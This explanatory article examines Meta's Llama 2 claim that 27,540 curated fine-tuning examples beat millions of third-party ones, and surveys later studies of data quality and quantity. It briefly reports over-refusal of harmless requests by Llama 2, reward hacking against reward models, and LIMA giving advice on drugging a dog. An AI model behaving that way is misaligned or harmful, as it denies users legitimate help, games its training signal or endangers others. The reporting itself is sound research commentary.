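# Llama 2's "Quality Is All You Need" Finding: 27,540 Written Examples Against Millions

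## How a language model is taught to answer, and what Meta claimed

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a family of conversational language models, with a technical report on how it had trained them. Under the heading "Quality Is All You Need", *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported that results "notably improved" when Meta set aside millions of ready-made training examples and used fewer, better ones written by paid annotators. Meta stopped collecting these written examples when it had 27,540.

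### What a base model does with a question

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, a developer runs text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one, and Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion of them. The result is a base model. It has learned a lot of grammar and many facts, but nothing in pretraining favours answering a question over continuing the text in some other plausible way.

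The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook, says that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy instead of answering. Fortune (2022) described the same problem with GPT-3, OpenAI's large base model of the time, which could respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with more requests of the same kind.

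Making the model bigger does not fix this. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models further on human examples and judgements and called the result InstructGPT. Their annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Careful prompting narrows the gap. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples before the question.

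The further training uses much less compute and data than pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) put it at under 2 percent of the pretraining amounts, and described it as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. If that is right, a modest number of examples might be enough. A stronger version of the idea became known in 2023 as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

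### Learning from written answers

The further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Its raw material is the demonstration, a prompt paired with an answer for the model to imitate. Take the prompt "What is the capital of France?" and the answer "Paris." The developer joins the two into one string of tokens and measures how much probability the model gives to each token of the answer, given everything before it. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative sum of the logarithms of those probabilities:

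$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, and θ is the model's parameters. Suppose the answer has three tokens: "Paris", the full stop, and a marker that ends the answer. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 1.61 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.94. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the loss falls to 0.17. The end marker counts toward the loss like any other token, so the model learns to stop after "Paris" instead of continuing with text about Germany.

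Pretraining uses the same formula but sums over every token. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer masks the prompt, so its tokens stay in the input and affect the model's predictions but add nothing to the loss. Touvron and colleagues did this for Llama 2-Chat, and it is common practice. The model learns "how to respond, not how to ask", as Nathan Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2* of his course on training language models.

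Because of masking, the model learns mostly from the written answers. The formula has no term for the quality of an answer, so training raises the probability of whatever the annotator typed, including padding and mistakes. Prompts affect training less directly, by determining which situations the model practises.

### Learning from judgements

People can also contribute without writing answers. In a preference comparison, an annotator reads two model answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. OpenAI sped this up for InstructGPT by having annotators rank four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The judgements are noisy. OpenAI's annotators agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

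No developer can keep a person on hand to grade every answer a model produces in training, so the comparisons go into a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single score, r(x, y). For each pair, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where y_c is the answer the annotator chose and y_r the one the annotator rejected. Only the difference in scores counts. A lead of two points corresponds to an 88 percent chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, and equal scores to an even chance. The fit is far from perfect. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on annotators whose choices had played no part in the training, the models predicted the preferred answer about 70 percent of the time.

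In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model then writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model can learn to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model but that people dislike.

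Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use the same scores. The developer generates several answers to a prompt (Lambert suggests 10 to 30 or more), keeps the one with the highest score, and fine-tunes the model on it with the same loss as before. The kept answer serves as a demonstration, but a model wrote it, and human judgement affects the choice only through the comparisons used to train the reward model.

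All this makes comparisons attractive if they are quicker to collect than demonstrations. The best measurement comes from an OpenAI project on summarising novels, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which timed annotators on short passages. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, writing a summary another 4, and choosing between two summaries 1.5. Because annotators usually made three comparisons for each passage they read, a comparison took 1.8 minutes in practice, against 6.5 for a demonstration.

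A comparison also carries much less information than a demonstration. They estimated that a comparison carries less than one bit, while a demonstration may carry thousands of bits. Comparisons were still useful once the model was decent. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as training on 10,000 demonstrations, but 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 demonstrations. So nearly two years before Llama 2, there was evidence, at least for summaries, for switching from writing answers to judging them after several thousand examples.

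The price gap is not always so wide. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, drew on published figures of 50 cents to a dollar for a human demonstration and 67 cents for a comparison, a ratio somewhere between two to one and one to one. Presumably the gap grows with the length and difficulty of the answer. They also found that comparisons cannot do the whole job. Models that went straight from base model to preference data did poorly at school mathematics, and spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations first largely fixed the problem. (Their main method learns from comparisons directly, with no separate reward model.)

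Touvron and colleagues add a reason unrelated to time. A model that imitates written answers also learns from the worst of them, and it cannot outperform the best of the writers. Judging answers avoids this limit because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. Lambert makes the same point in *Lecture 8* and extends it to models.

### Two habits of data collection before July 2023

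Developers had two established ways of getting demonstrations. One was to convert datasets that language-processing researchers had spent years building for particular tasks. A dataset might contain pairs of sentences, each with a label recording whether the second sentence follows from the first. Developers could put an instruction in front of each pair and turn the label into a "yes" or "no", making every record a demonstration at almost no cost. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) did this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, with a model they called FLAN. They grouped datasets by type of task, trained on all groups but one, and tested on the one left out. Performance on the unseen tasks improved as they added more groups to the training.

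That result encouraged researchers to build larger collections, and they grew quickly. UnifiedQA had about 750,000 examples in May 2020. Flan 2022 had about 15 million across 1,836 tasks. Chung and colleagues at Google first used it, and *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes it. xP3, a multilingual collection from autumn 2022, had 81 million. These collections are all or a large part of the third-party instruction data that Meta's report refers to. Meta began with the Flan data before turning to its own annotators.

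The people who built these collections thought composition mattered as well as size. Longpre and colleagues found that scores on unseen tasks kept rising with the number of tasks, up to the full 1,836, for all but their smallest model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, their 3-billion-parameter model scored 50.3. The score fell to 45.4 when they stopped balancing the sources, and to 41.7 when they left out inverted tasks, in which the model receives the answer and has to produce the question. They warned against expecting gains from still more tasks without attention to diversity and quality.

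The other practice was to pay people to write example answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. Some prompts came from the contractors and others from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with written answers for the supervised stage, another 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

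More than a year before Meta's report, OpenAI also compared the two approaches directly. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some 13,000 written demonstrations, another on roughly a million converted examples from FLAN, and a third on roughly a million from T0, a similar collection. The model trained on demonstrations did better on customers' prompts. The FLAN version won 29.8 percent of comparisons against it, and the T0 version won 26.8 percent.

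The comparison didn't isolate quality, though, because the test prompts came from the same source as many of the training prompts, which favored the written demonstrations. OpenAI explained the result mainly by how well the training data matched what customers wanted. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in academic datasets, made up about 18 percent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. A converted dataset can therefore be entirely accurate and still train a model for the wrong tasks. Ouyang and colleagues thought the broadest model would train on both kinds of data.

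### Three claims in one slogan

Meta's version of the finding was blunter and more widely repeated. Touvron and colleagues likened it to LIMA, a study by Zhou and colleagues from the same year that also got good results with a small, clean set of examples. Taken as general advice, "Quality Is All You Need" combines three claims that need different evidence.

The quality claim is that good examples work better than bad ones. Testing it requires holding the number of examples fixed while varying their quality, and deciding what "good" covers. Meta complained that much third-party data lacked "diversity and quality", especially for dialogue. This complaint covers narrow coverage and poor fit as well as bad writing.

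Meta also claimed that a small number of examples is enough. A test of this claim would keep the quality of the examples constant and add more until the model stopped improving. The number needed also depends on what training follows. A set large enough to prepare a model for RLHF may be far too small without it, and Meta followed its 27,540 demonstrations with more than 1.4 million preference comparisons.

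The authorship claim is that people need not write the examples, because a model can. Meta based this on a small check in which answers from its fine-tuned model often compared well with the annotators' own. That is a good reason to stop paying for more writing of the same sort, but it doesn't show that a model trained on such synthetic data would turn out as well as one trained on human answers. Testing that would take two training runs on the same prompts, one with each kind of answer. Meta still relied on people, but moved their effort from writing answers to judging them.

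Any of these claims could be true without the others. A developer who trains on several million model-written answers, after discarding the weak ones, relies on the quality and authorship claims but ignores the quantity claim.

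## Meta's own report: what it did, measured and left out

Meta's account of how it chose its training examples takes up a few short paragraphs of a long technical report, plus an appendix about the annotators. The team describes what it did while building a product and says the results improved, but readers have to take the improvement largely on trust.

### From several thousand examples to 27,540

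Meta started with the Flan data, then collected several thousand good demonstrations from outside vendors and continued until it had 27,540. Touvron and colleagues give no scores for the stages in between, so outsiders can't tell how much, if at all, the last 10,000 demonstrations helped.

Meta's 27,540 examples were few compared with public collections of tens of millions, but that was a fairly ordinary number for a company building a chatbot. OpenAI had used about half as many for InstructGPT. Nathan Lambert, in *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM* (2023), thought Meta's count was close to what Anthropic had reported and to the rumours about OpenAI, which he put on the order of 10,000.

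The annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers, for single questions and for longer conversations. Touvron and colleagues print two examples. One prompt asks for a poem to help someone remember the first ten chemical elements, one to a line, and the annotator answers in rhymes that mostly work. The other asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the annotator politely declines and suggests constructive feedback instead.

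### What Meta meant by quality

The second example, a refusal, shows that "quality" covered company policy as well as good writing, since another developer could reasonably have discarded it. Meta asked annotators for informative, truthful, relevant, clear and harmless answers, and told them to put harmlessness first whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic answer.

Candidates had to pass four tests before they could work on the data:

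1. A 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, with a pass mark of 90 percent on the first part and an average score of 4 on the other two.
2. A set of 42 questions on sensitive topics and on ranking answers, including two answers to write. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria 80 percent of the time and score 4 out of 5 for the writing.
3. A set of 31 questions on grading and ranking answers. Candidates had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26.
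4. A writing test, with answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts. Meta's staff graded these by hand and wanted an average above 4.

So the second and third tests selected people who shared the judgement of Meta's staff. Content managers then reviewed the finished examples and approved those that met four criteria. An answer had to be consistent with the earlier conversation, follow the prompt's instructions, contain no grammatical, spelling or other writing errors, and avoid four kinds of harmful content (help with crime, encouragement of dangerous behaviour, abuse, and sexually explicit material). Reviewers could fix small problems themselves, including those of structure and style. They rejected anything that needed major changes and sent it back with feedback.

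This is the closest Meta came to publishing a definition of quality, and it has two gaps. Truthfulness appears in the instructions to writers but not among the four approval criteria, so reviewers could in principle approve a fluent, polite and wrong answer. The criteria also apply to one example at a time, so reviewers can't use them to judge whether the whole set covers enough kinds of request, although lack of diversity was half of Meta's complaint about third-party data. Touvron and colleagues don't report how many examples the reviewers rejected.

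Lambert noticed that the paper offered little to people working with public datasets. He wrote that everyone knew some of those datasets were biased and strange, but not how to fix them easily, and he suspected the answer was a lot of manual labour. The appendix supports his suspicion for Meta's own examples, but reading every example by hand is practical only for a set as small as Meta's 27,540, not for 81 million.

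Touvron and colleagues observed that, even with tests and reviews in place, different annotation platforms and vendors could lead to "markedly different" model performance. This may be better evidence for the quality claim than the headline result. The vendors were all writing examples for the same chat model, presumably under similar guidelines, so their data should have differed less in format and subject than Meta's data differed from Flan. But Meta didn't report scores, the number of examples from each vendor, or what the better vendors did differently. A developer can learn from the finding only that data bought from a vendor still needs checking.

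### A very short training run

Meta trained on the demonstrations for two epochs, meaning that the model saw each of them twice. The batch size was 64 sequences, and each sequence could hold 4,096 tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, started at 0.00002 and fell along a cosine curve. If every demonstration had taken up a sequence of its own, the number of adjustments would have been

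$$\frac{27{,}540 \times 2}{64} \approx 861$$

That is an upper limit, because Meta joined the examples end to end to fill each sequence, a practice called packing. Touvron and colleagues don't give the average length of a demonstration. Assuming 300 tokens for prompt and answer together, the number falls to

$$\frac{27{,}540 \times 300 \times 2}{64 \times 4{,}096} \approx 63$$

Longer examples would raise the number of adjustments. Meta's preference data averaged about 800 tokens per example, counting earlier turns of the conversation. If the demonstrations were that long, the fine-tuning run would come to about 168 adjustments. Pretraining took roughly 500,000, each on a batch of 4 million tokens. At 300 tokens each, all the demonstrations would have filled about two pretraining batches.

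A run this short can hardly teach the model much new knowledge, which fits OpenAI's idea that fine-tuning mostly unlocks what the model already has. The short run also complicates the comparison with third-party data, because a run on several million examples under the same settings would adjust the model many more times and move it further from its starting point. Meta doesn't say whether it allowed for this difference.

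### The check of 180 examples

Meta stopped collecting written examples partly because of a check on its annotators. The team manually compared the human answers in 180 examples with answers sampled from the fine-tuned model, and was surprised to find that the model's answers were "often competitive" with the handwritten ones.

There is no score behind that phrase. Suppose Meta had reported that people preferred the model's answer exactly half the time. With 180 examples, the 95 percent margin of error would be

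$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{180}} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7 percentage points either way. The true rate could be anywhere from 43 to 57 percent, which leaves room for a model that is somewhat worse than its annotators and for one that is somewhat better. Touvron and colleagues also leave out whether the judges knew which answer was which, which size of model wrote the answers, and whether the 180 prompts came from the training set. If they did, the model had already seen the human answers twice.

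For a decision about where to spend an annotation budget, such a rough impression is probably good enough.

Meta made a similar observation in safety training. Annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, and the safe answers the model should have given. The model quickly learned the pattern, and its safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. After only a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta switched entirely to RLHF for safety. More detail isn't necessarily better, and here too the report gives no measurement.

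A smaller experiment with dates also suggests that a few examples can be enough. Meta collected 1,000 demonstrations about time, such as how long ago Barack Obama became president, each with the date of the question attached. The team then tried dozens of examples by hand, and the model handled time sensibly. However, this was one narrow behaviour, and pretraining had probably prepared the model for it.

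### The missing comparison

Touvron and colleagues provide no table to support their central claim that results improved when Meta dropped the millions of third-party examples. They don't say what they measured, which prompts or model size they used, or how large the improvement was.

Even a large, carefully measured improvement would be hard to attribute to better-written answers, because Meta's examples differed from the third-party ones in other ways. The third-party examples came largely from academic tasks, while Meta's were conversations. Meta's also followed a single company's policy on tone and refusals, and probably covered different subjects. Any of these differences could have produced a better chatbot even if the individual answers were no better written. OpenAI's earlier comparison with Flan had the same weakness, but OpenAI at least published the win rates.

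Meta reduced the number of examples and raised their quality at the same time. If the improvement is real, the gain from better examples outweighed any loss from using fewer, but there may still have been a loss. To find out, Meta would have had to compare its 27,540 examples with, say, 5,000 and 100,000 of the same quality.

It isn't clear from the paper how completely Meta set the public data aside. The model card, the standard summary at its end, lists "publicly available instruction datasets" among the fine-tuning data, along with over a million new human-annotated examples. The public datasets may have been used only for the early models trained on Flan, or some public examples may have stayed in the final mix.

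Meta's detailed published evaluations can't fill the gap, because people rated the finished chat models, after RLHF. The 70-billion-parameter version won 36 percent of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5 percent. Touvron and colleagues caution that the test prompts included no coding or reasoning, two areas where a small set of conversational examples might fall short.

### Why Meta moved from writing to judging

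Many on the team at first preferred written demonstrations, because each one carries a denser signal and reinforcement learning had a reputation for being unstable. The project changed their minds. Their main argument is about the limits of imitating human writers. They add that a model will sometimes take an approach no annotator would have thought of, and that people can still judge the result, much as someone who can't paint can appreciate and criticise a painting. They suggest that supervised data "may no longer be the gold standard".

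The safety observation fits this argument well. A model trained by imitation can beat its average teacher, as Meta's apparently did in the detail of its responses, and still be unable to beat the best one.

As evidence, Touvron and colleagues plot the reward-model scores of successive versions, from supervised fine-tuning through RLHF. The worst answers gradually disappear and the whole distribution moves towards higher scores. This fits their claim, but RLHF trains the model to get high scores from a reward model, so scores should rise whether or not people like the answers better. Meta did check its reward models against human ratings, and the scores generally rose with rated quality. With GPT-4 as the judge, the final version also beat ChatGPT more than 60 percent of the time, not counting ties.

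Touvron and colleagues offer less support for their claim that people judge more consistently than they write. They call it "arguably" true and don't measure it. Their helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 percent of pairs where the annotator had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 54.7 percent where the difference was negligible, which is close to guessing. These close pairs became much more common as the model improved. So judging may also reach a limit, when the model's answers are all so good that annotators can't reliably tell them apart.

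### The other million examples

Meta kept only its demonstration set small. It collected 1,418,091 preference comparisons of its own, about 51 for every demonstration, in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356, nine times the number of demonstrations. The reward models were still getting more accurate as data arrived, which Touvron and colleagues took as a sign that more annotation would improve them further. A developer who read only the heading "Quality Is All You Need" would misunderstand where most of Meta's annotation effort went.

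How much this cost is guesswork. Lambert estimated the cost of the preference data from vendors' market rates, but the figures in his first post are inconsistent after a correction. The summary gives about $25 million, the body gives $20 million next to "$8million+", and a note at the top says the estimate was off by a factor of two. In his second post on the model, Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, he settles on about $8 million, explains that he had confused prompts with conversational turns, and puts the whole project at $20 million to $45 million. Even $8 million is about $5.60 per comparison, more than eight times the 67 cents that Raghavendra and colleagues took from published figures, though Meta's comparisons involved long conversations.

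The demonstrations probably accounted for a small part of Meta's spending on annotation, whatever it paid for them. If writing one took 3.6 times as long as making a comparison, the ratio OpenAI measured for summaries of novels, then all 27,540 took about 7 percent as much labour as the comparisons. Meta could have doubled the number of demonstrations without adding much to the total. That makes it more plausible that the team stopped because it saw little benefit in collecting more, and not simply to save money.

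Meta also used third-party data to train its reward models. It started with about 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training mix because they did no visible harm and might help the models generalise. This is largely consistent with its decision to set aside third-party demonstrations. A demonstration teaches the model to reproduce an answer, flaws included, whereas a comparison is useful as long as it ranks two answers correctly, even if both are poor.

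The final model learned to imitate other answers besides the 27,540 demonstrations. For the first four rounds of RLHF, Meta used only rejection sampling, which trained the model to imitate its own highest-scoring answers. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated these answers, but the smaller chat models trained on them too, so they learned partly from a larger model's text. Meta doesn't say how many such answers there were.

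One experiment in the report, on safety, does vary the amount of data systematically. Meta fine-tuned the base model six times, each time on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness samples plus a different share, from none to all, of another 100,000 or so safety samples. Touvron and colleagues describe this as part of the RLHF stage but say the training followed the supervised recipe, with two epochs. They don't explain where the samples came from, but most can't have been annotators' demonstrations, since the largest run used about 36 times as many samples as Meta had demonstrations.

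Safety scores rose substantially as Meta added safety data, and the worst answers became rarer. The average helpfulness score stayed level, which Touvron and colleagues attribute to the large amount of helpfulness data already in the mix. Meta scored the answers with its own reward models. Even so, the result usefully qualifies the 27,540 finding, because here more data helped. Touvron and colleagues describe safety as a long-tail problem, in which a small number of very specific cases cause the trouble, and it makes sense that a model would need many examples to cover them.

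The extra safety data also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. Even with all of that data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary prompts. Meta also tested it on 210 prompts written to sound dangerous when they weren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Interconnects put the refusal rate on these at up to 27 percent, and reported that users of the released model were already annoyed by its refusals to explain how to make spicy mayo.

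## Controlled experiments on the quality and number of examples

Meta never published a comparison that separates the quality of Llama 2's examples from their number, but other researchers have run such experiments. The best-known are in "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment", published in May 2023, two months before Llama 2. Most of the LIMA team also worked at Meta, so its results aren't independent confirmation.

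### LIMA's thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that almost everything a model knows and can do comes from pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If the base model can already write like a helpful assistant and fine-tuning only has to pick out that style, they reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

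"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 examples without RLHF. The researchers took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote another 200 themselves, and adapted the last 50 from an academic collection. Despite the small dataset, the training run wasn't especially short. They kept a version of the model from between the 5th and 10th pass through the data, which at 32 examples per batch means roughly 160 to 310 updates to the model's weights, compared with the 63 to 168 estimated above for Llama 2-Chat's 27,540 demonstrations.

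Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57 percent. LIMA's answer was rated equal or better in 58 percent of cases against Google's Bard and 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. The crowd workers also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples with answers written by an OpenAI model. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts themselves, and they acknowledge that the people writing test prompts and training prompts had been in contact.

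The Alpaca comparison changes quality and quantity together, as Meta's did. To separate them, Zhou and colleagues ran smaller experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 6:

- **Quality.** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a model that scored about 0.5 points higher than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers.
- **Diversity.** 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples, on many subjects, beat 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question.
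- **Quantity.** Increasing the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold brought no improvement.

The quality result is real but hard to interpret, because the filter did several things at once. It kept highly upvoted answers, but it also removed answers that were under 1,200 characters or written in the first person. The plateau supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. All the examples came from one source, so each doubling added more of the same kind of answer, and the only judge was a model that may not detect incorrect answers.

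LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no dialogues, and the model lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test chats. After the researchers added 30, the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty examples can't have taught the model much about the world, so it must have been largely able to converse already.

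LIMA did less well on safety. Its training data included 13 examples of partial or full refusal, and it responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog, the model suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it. This agrees with Meta's later experience that training a model to be safe takes many examples.

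### What researchers measured as quality

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li et al., 2023), released in the same month as Llama 2, used a model for the kind of reviewing that Meta's staff did by hand. ChatGPT scored all 52,002 Alpaca examples for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 5, and the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 rated the resulting model above one trained on the full set. Three human raters also favored it, with 63 wins, 33 losses and 64 ties on 160 prompts.

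Chen and colleagues also trained a model on about 9,000 Alpaca examples drawn at random, and the model trained on the filtered set beat that one too. Both sets had the same number of examples from the same source, so this comparison is much better evidence for the quality claim than anything in Meta's report. Cutting the filtered set to 6,000 or 3,000 examples made the model worse on all four sets of test prompts, so the result doesn't show that fewer examples are better. On MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, the 13-billion-parameter model did best with all 52,002 examples, including the bad ones (47.89 against 46.12).

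ChatGPT's accuracy score wasn't essential for choosing good examples. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. When they trained Llama 2 7B on these, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a model trained on LIMA's hand-picked set in 46.3 percent of comparisons, and preferred the LIMA model's in 28.3 percent. Training on the longest answers also beat training on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had scored highest, even though ChatGPT had given most of the long ones only 3.5. The exception was Llama 2 13B, where the longest answers didn't beat LIMA's data.

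Length alone can't explain the win, even though model judges tend to favour long answers, because the model trained on LIMA's data wrote answers of about the same length. People who had been told to ignore length also preferred the long-answer model to the full-Alpaca one in 71 percent of 425 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the 1,000 answers with better structure and more detail. With the same prompts and the same number of examples, the lead over LIMA grew to 59.9 percent against 20.2, averaged over three base models.

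These results come from old models and a poor dataset. The advantage over ChatGPT's scoring was smaller on Evol-Instruct, a better dataset, presumably because it had fewer bad examples for any rule to remove.

A more recent study separates the possible meanings of quality more carefully. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared four measures:

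- the length of the whole example
- the ratio of answer length to prompt length
- how rare the answer's words are
- how similar the prompt and answer are in meaning

For each measure, they sorted the examples, split them into three groups with about the same number of tokens, and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. They did this with two base models and two datasets (one of them Flan), for a total of 48 runs.

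The ratio was the most consistent predictor. Models trained on the examples with the highest ratios had lower perplexity, meaning they assigned higher probability to the reference answers in a validation set. Similarity in meaning also seemed to help on one dataset, but largely because the most similar pairs there tended to have high ratios. On Flan, removing the high-ratio examples changed the similarity results considerably, while removing the most similar pairs barely changed the ratio results.

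Necula and colleagues used a single random seed, trained on 10 percent samples, and looked only at early training. When a model judge graded the answers, the confidence intervals for the three groups overlapped heavily.

Part of the apparent effect of quality may come from quantity, measured in answer tokens rather than examples. When prompts are masked, only answer tokens count toward the loss, so if two groups of examples have the same total number of tokens, the group with longer answers and shorter prompts gives the model more to learn from. This would also help explain why converted classification datasets, with their one-word answers, made poor training data for a chatbot.

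### Whether a few thousand examples are enough

The best early support for small sets came from *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned two open models on random subsets of larger collections. The 30-billion-parameter model did as well on a suite of standard benchmarks with 1,000 examples as with the full 56,200. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 5,000 of 59,300. Because the subsets were random, small sets seem to have been enough here even without selecting examples for quality.

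On open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated the larger model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples above the one trained on the random 1,000 in 79.5 percent of comparisons, and above the one trained on all 56,200 in 60.7 percent. But the LIMA-trained models did worse on the benchmarks. Jha and colleagues got good results on both kinds of test by combining LIMA's set with the random subset, which came to only 2,000 examples for the larger model. They trained each model once, so small differences may be noise, but a small set apparently has to contain examples of whatever the developer intends to test.

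Jha and colleagues' benchmarks lean heavily on knowledge and reading comprehension. Results look different for skills that a model can practise. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of up to about 10,000 examples, in mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. (Two of the three work at Scale AI, a company that sells training data.) Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

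$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If b were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply the score by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, and ten times the data would multiply it by about 1.6. Each further point takes more examples than the last, but under this law the gains never stop. The law can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent.

They also had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

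Their most awkward result for LIMA came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. The first model solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the second 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the first model's chatty answers 84.4 percent of the time and the second's 0.24 percent. Zhou and colleagues found their plateau in grades from a weaker judge, so extra examples might have improved accuracy without affecting those grades.

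Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested conditions closer to Meta's. They mainly used Llama 2 7B, the base model of the smallest Llama 2-Chat, and a pool of 5.8 million public examples, mostly from Flan and model-written answers to Flan prompts. They tried several automatic methods of choosing 326,000 examples from this pool, and all but two did worse than a random sample balanced across sources.

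The most successful method, RDS+, starts from a few dozen to a few hundred sample questions with answers. It runs these and every example in the pool through the model, compares the model's internal representations, and picks the examples closest to each sample in turn. Training on 326,000 examples picked this way gave practically the same average score on seven tests as training on all 5.8 million. Training on more than a million picked examples gave a higher average than training on the full pool.

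So a developer could discard 94 percent of this pool without hurting performance, which supports Meta's low opinion of such data. But the remaining 326,000 examples are still about 12 times Meta's number. The number needed also depends on how many tasks the model has to handle. Ivison and colleagues trained a separate model for each test, using 10,000 well-chosen examples apiece. These models averaged 50.5, against 50.9 for the single model trained on 326,000.

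There is also no universal set of good examples for RDS+ to find. With a newer pool and Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ averaged 76.1 when the sample questions resembled the tests. When the questions came from a general chatbot benchmark, it averaged 67.3, compared with 74.7 for random selection.

Large modern collections have already been through some filtering, and further filtering seems to bring only modest gains. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) had a model rate every example in two of them, Tulu 3's fine-tuning mixture (940,000 examples) and SmolTalk (1.04 million). They merged the best into a set of 808,000, 14 percent smaller than Tulu 3's mixture and 23 percent smaller than SmolTalk. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.62 over 14 benchmarks when trained on the merged set, against 50.32 with Tulu 3's mixture and 51.38 with SmolTalk. The published scores for two of the benchmarks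 are identical throughout, almost certainly by mistake, so the 0.24-point lead over SmolTalk means very little.

Their first attempt, on a tenth of the data, is more instructive. A model trained on examples selected for quality alone scored below one trained on an unfiltered sample of SmolTalk. The filter had removed too many examples from certain categories. Requests for information, for instance, made up 12 percent of the selected set, compared with 20 percent in SmolTalk and 25 percent in Tulu. Adding back 3,000 slightly lower-rated examples from those categories recovered part of the loss.

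Because the trial used representative samples, Djuhera and colleagues' results also contain the comparison missing from Meta's report, with quality and composition held roughly constant and ten times as many examples. They don't draw attention to it, but the scores for Llama 3.1 8B are there:

| Benchmark | Tulu, 100,000 | Tulu, all | SmolTalk, 100,000 | SmolTalk, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 65.88 | 74.37 | 67.70 | 74.75 |
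| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.03 | 74.09 | 65.66 | 74.51 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 50.61 | 58.54 | 52.44 | 54.51 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.27 | 62.90 | 62.61 | 62.88 |

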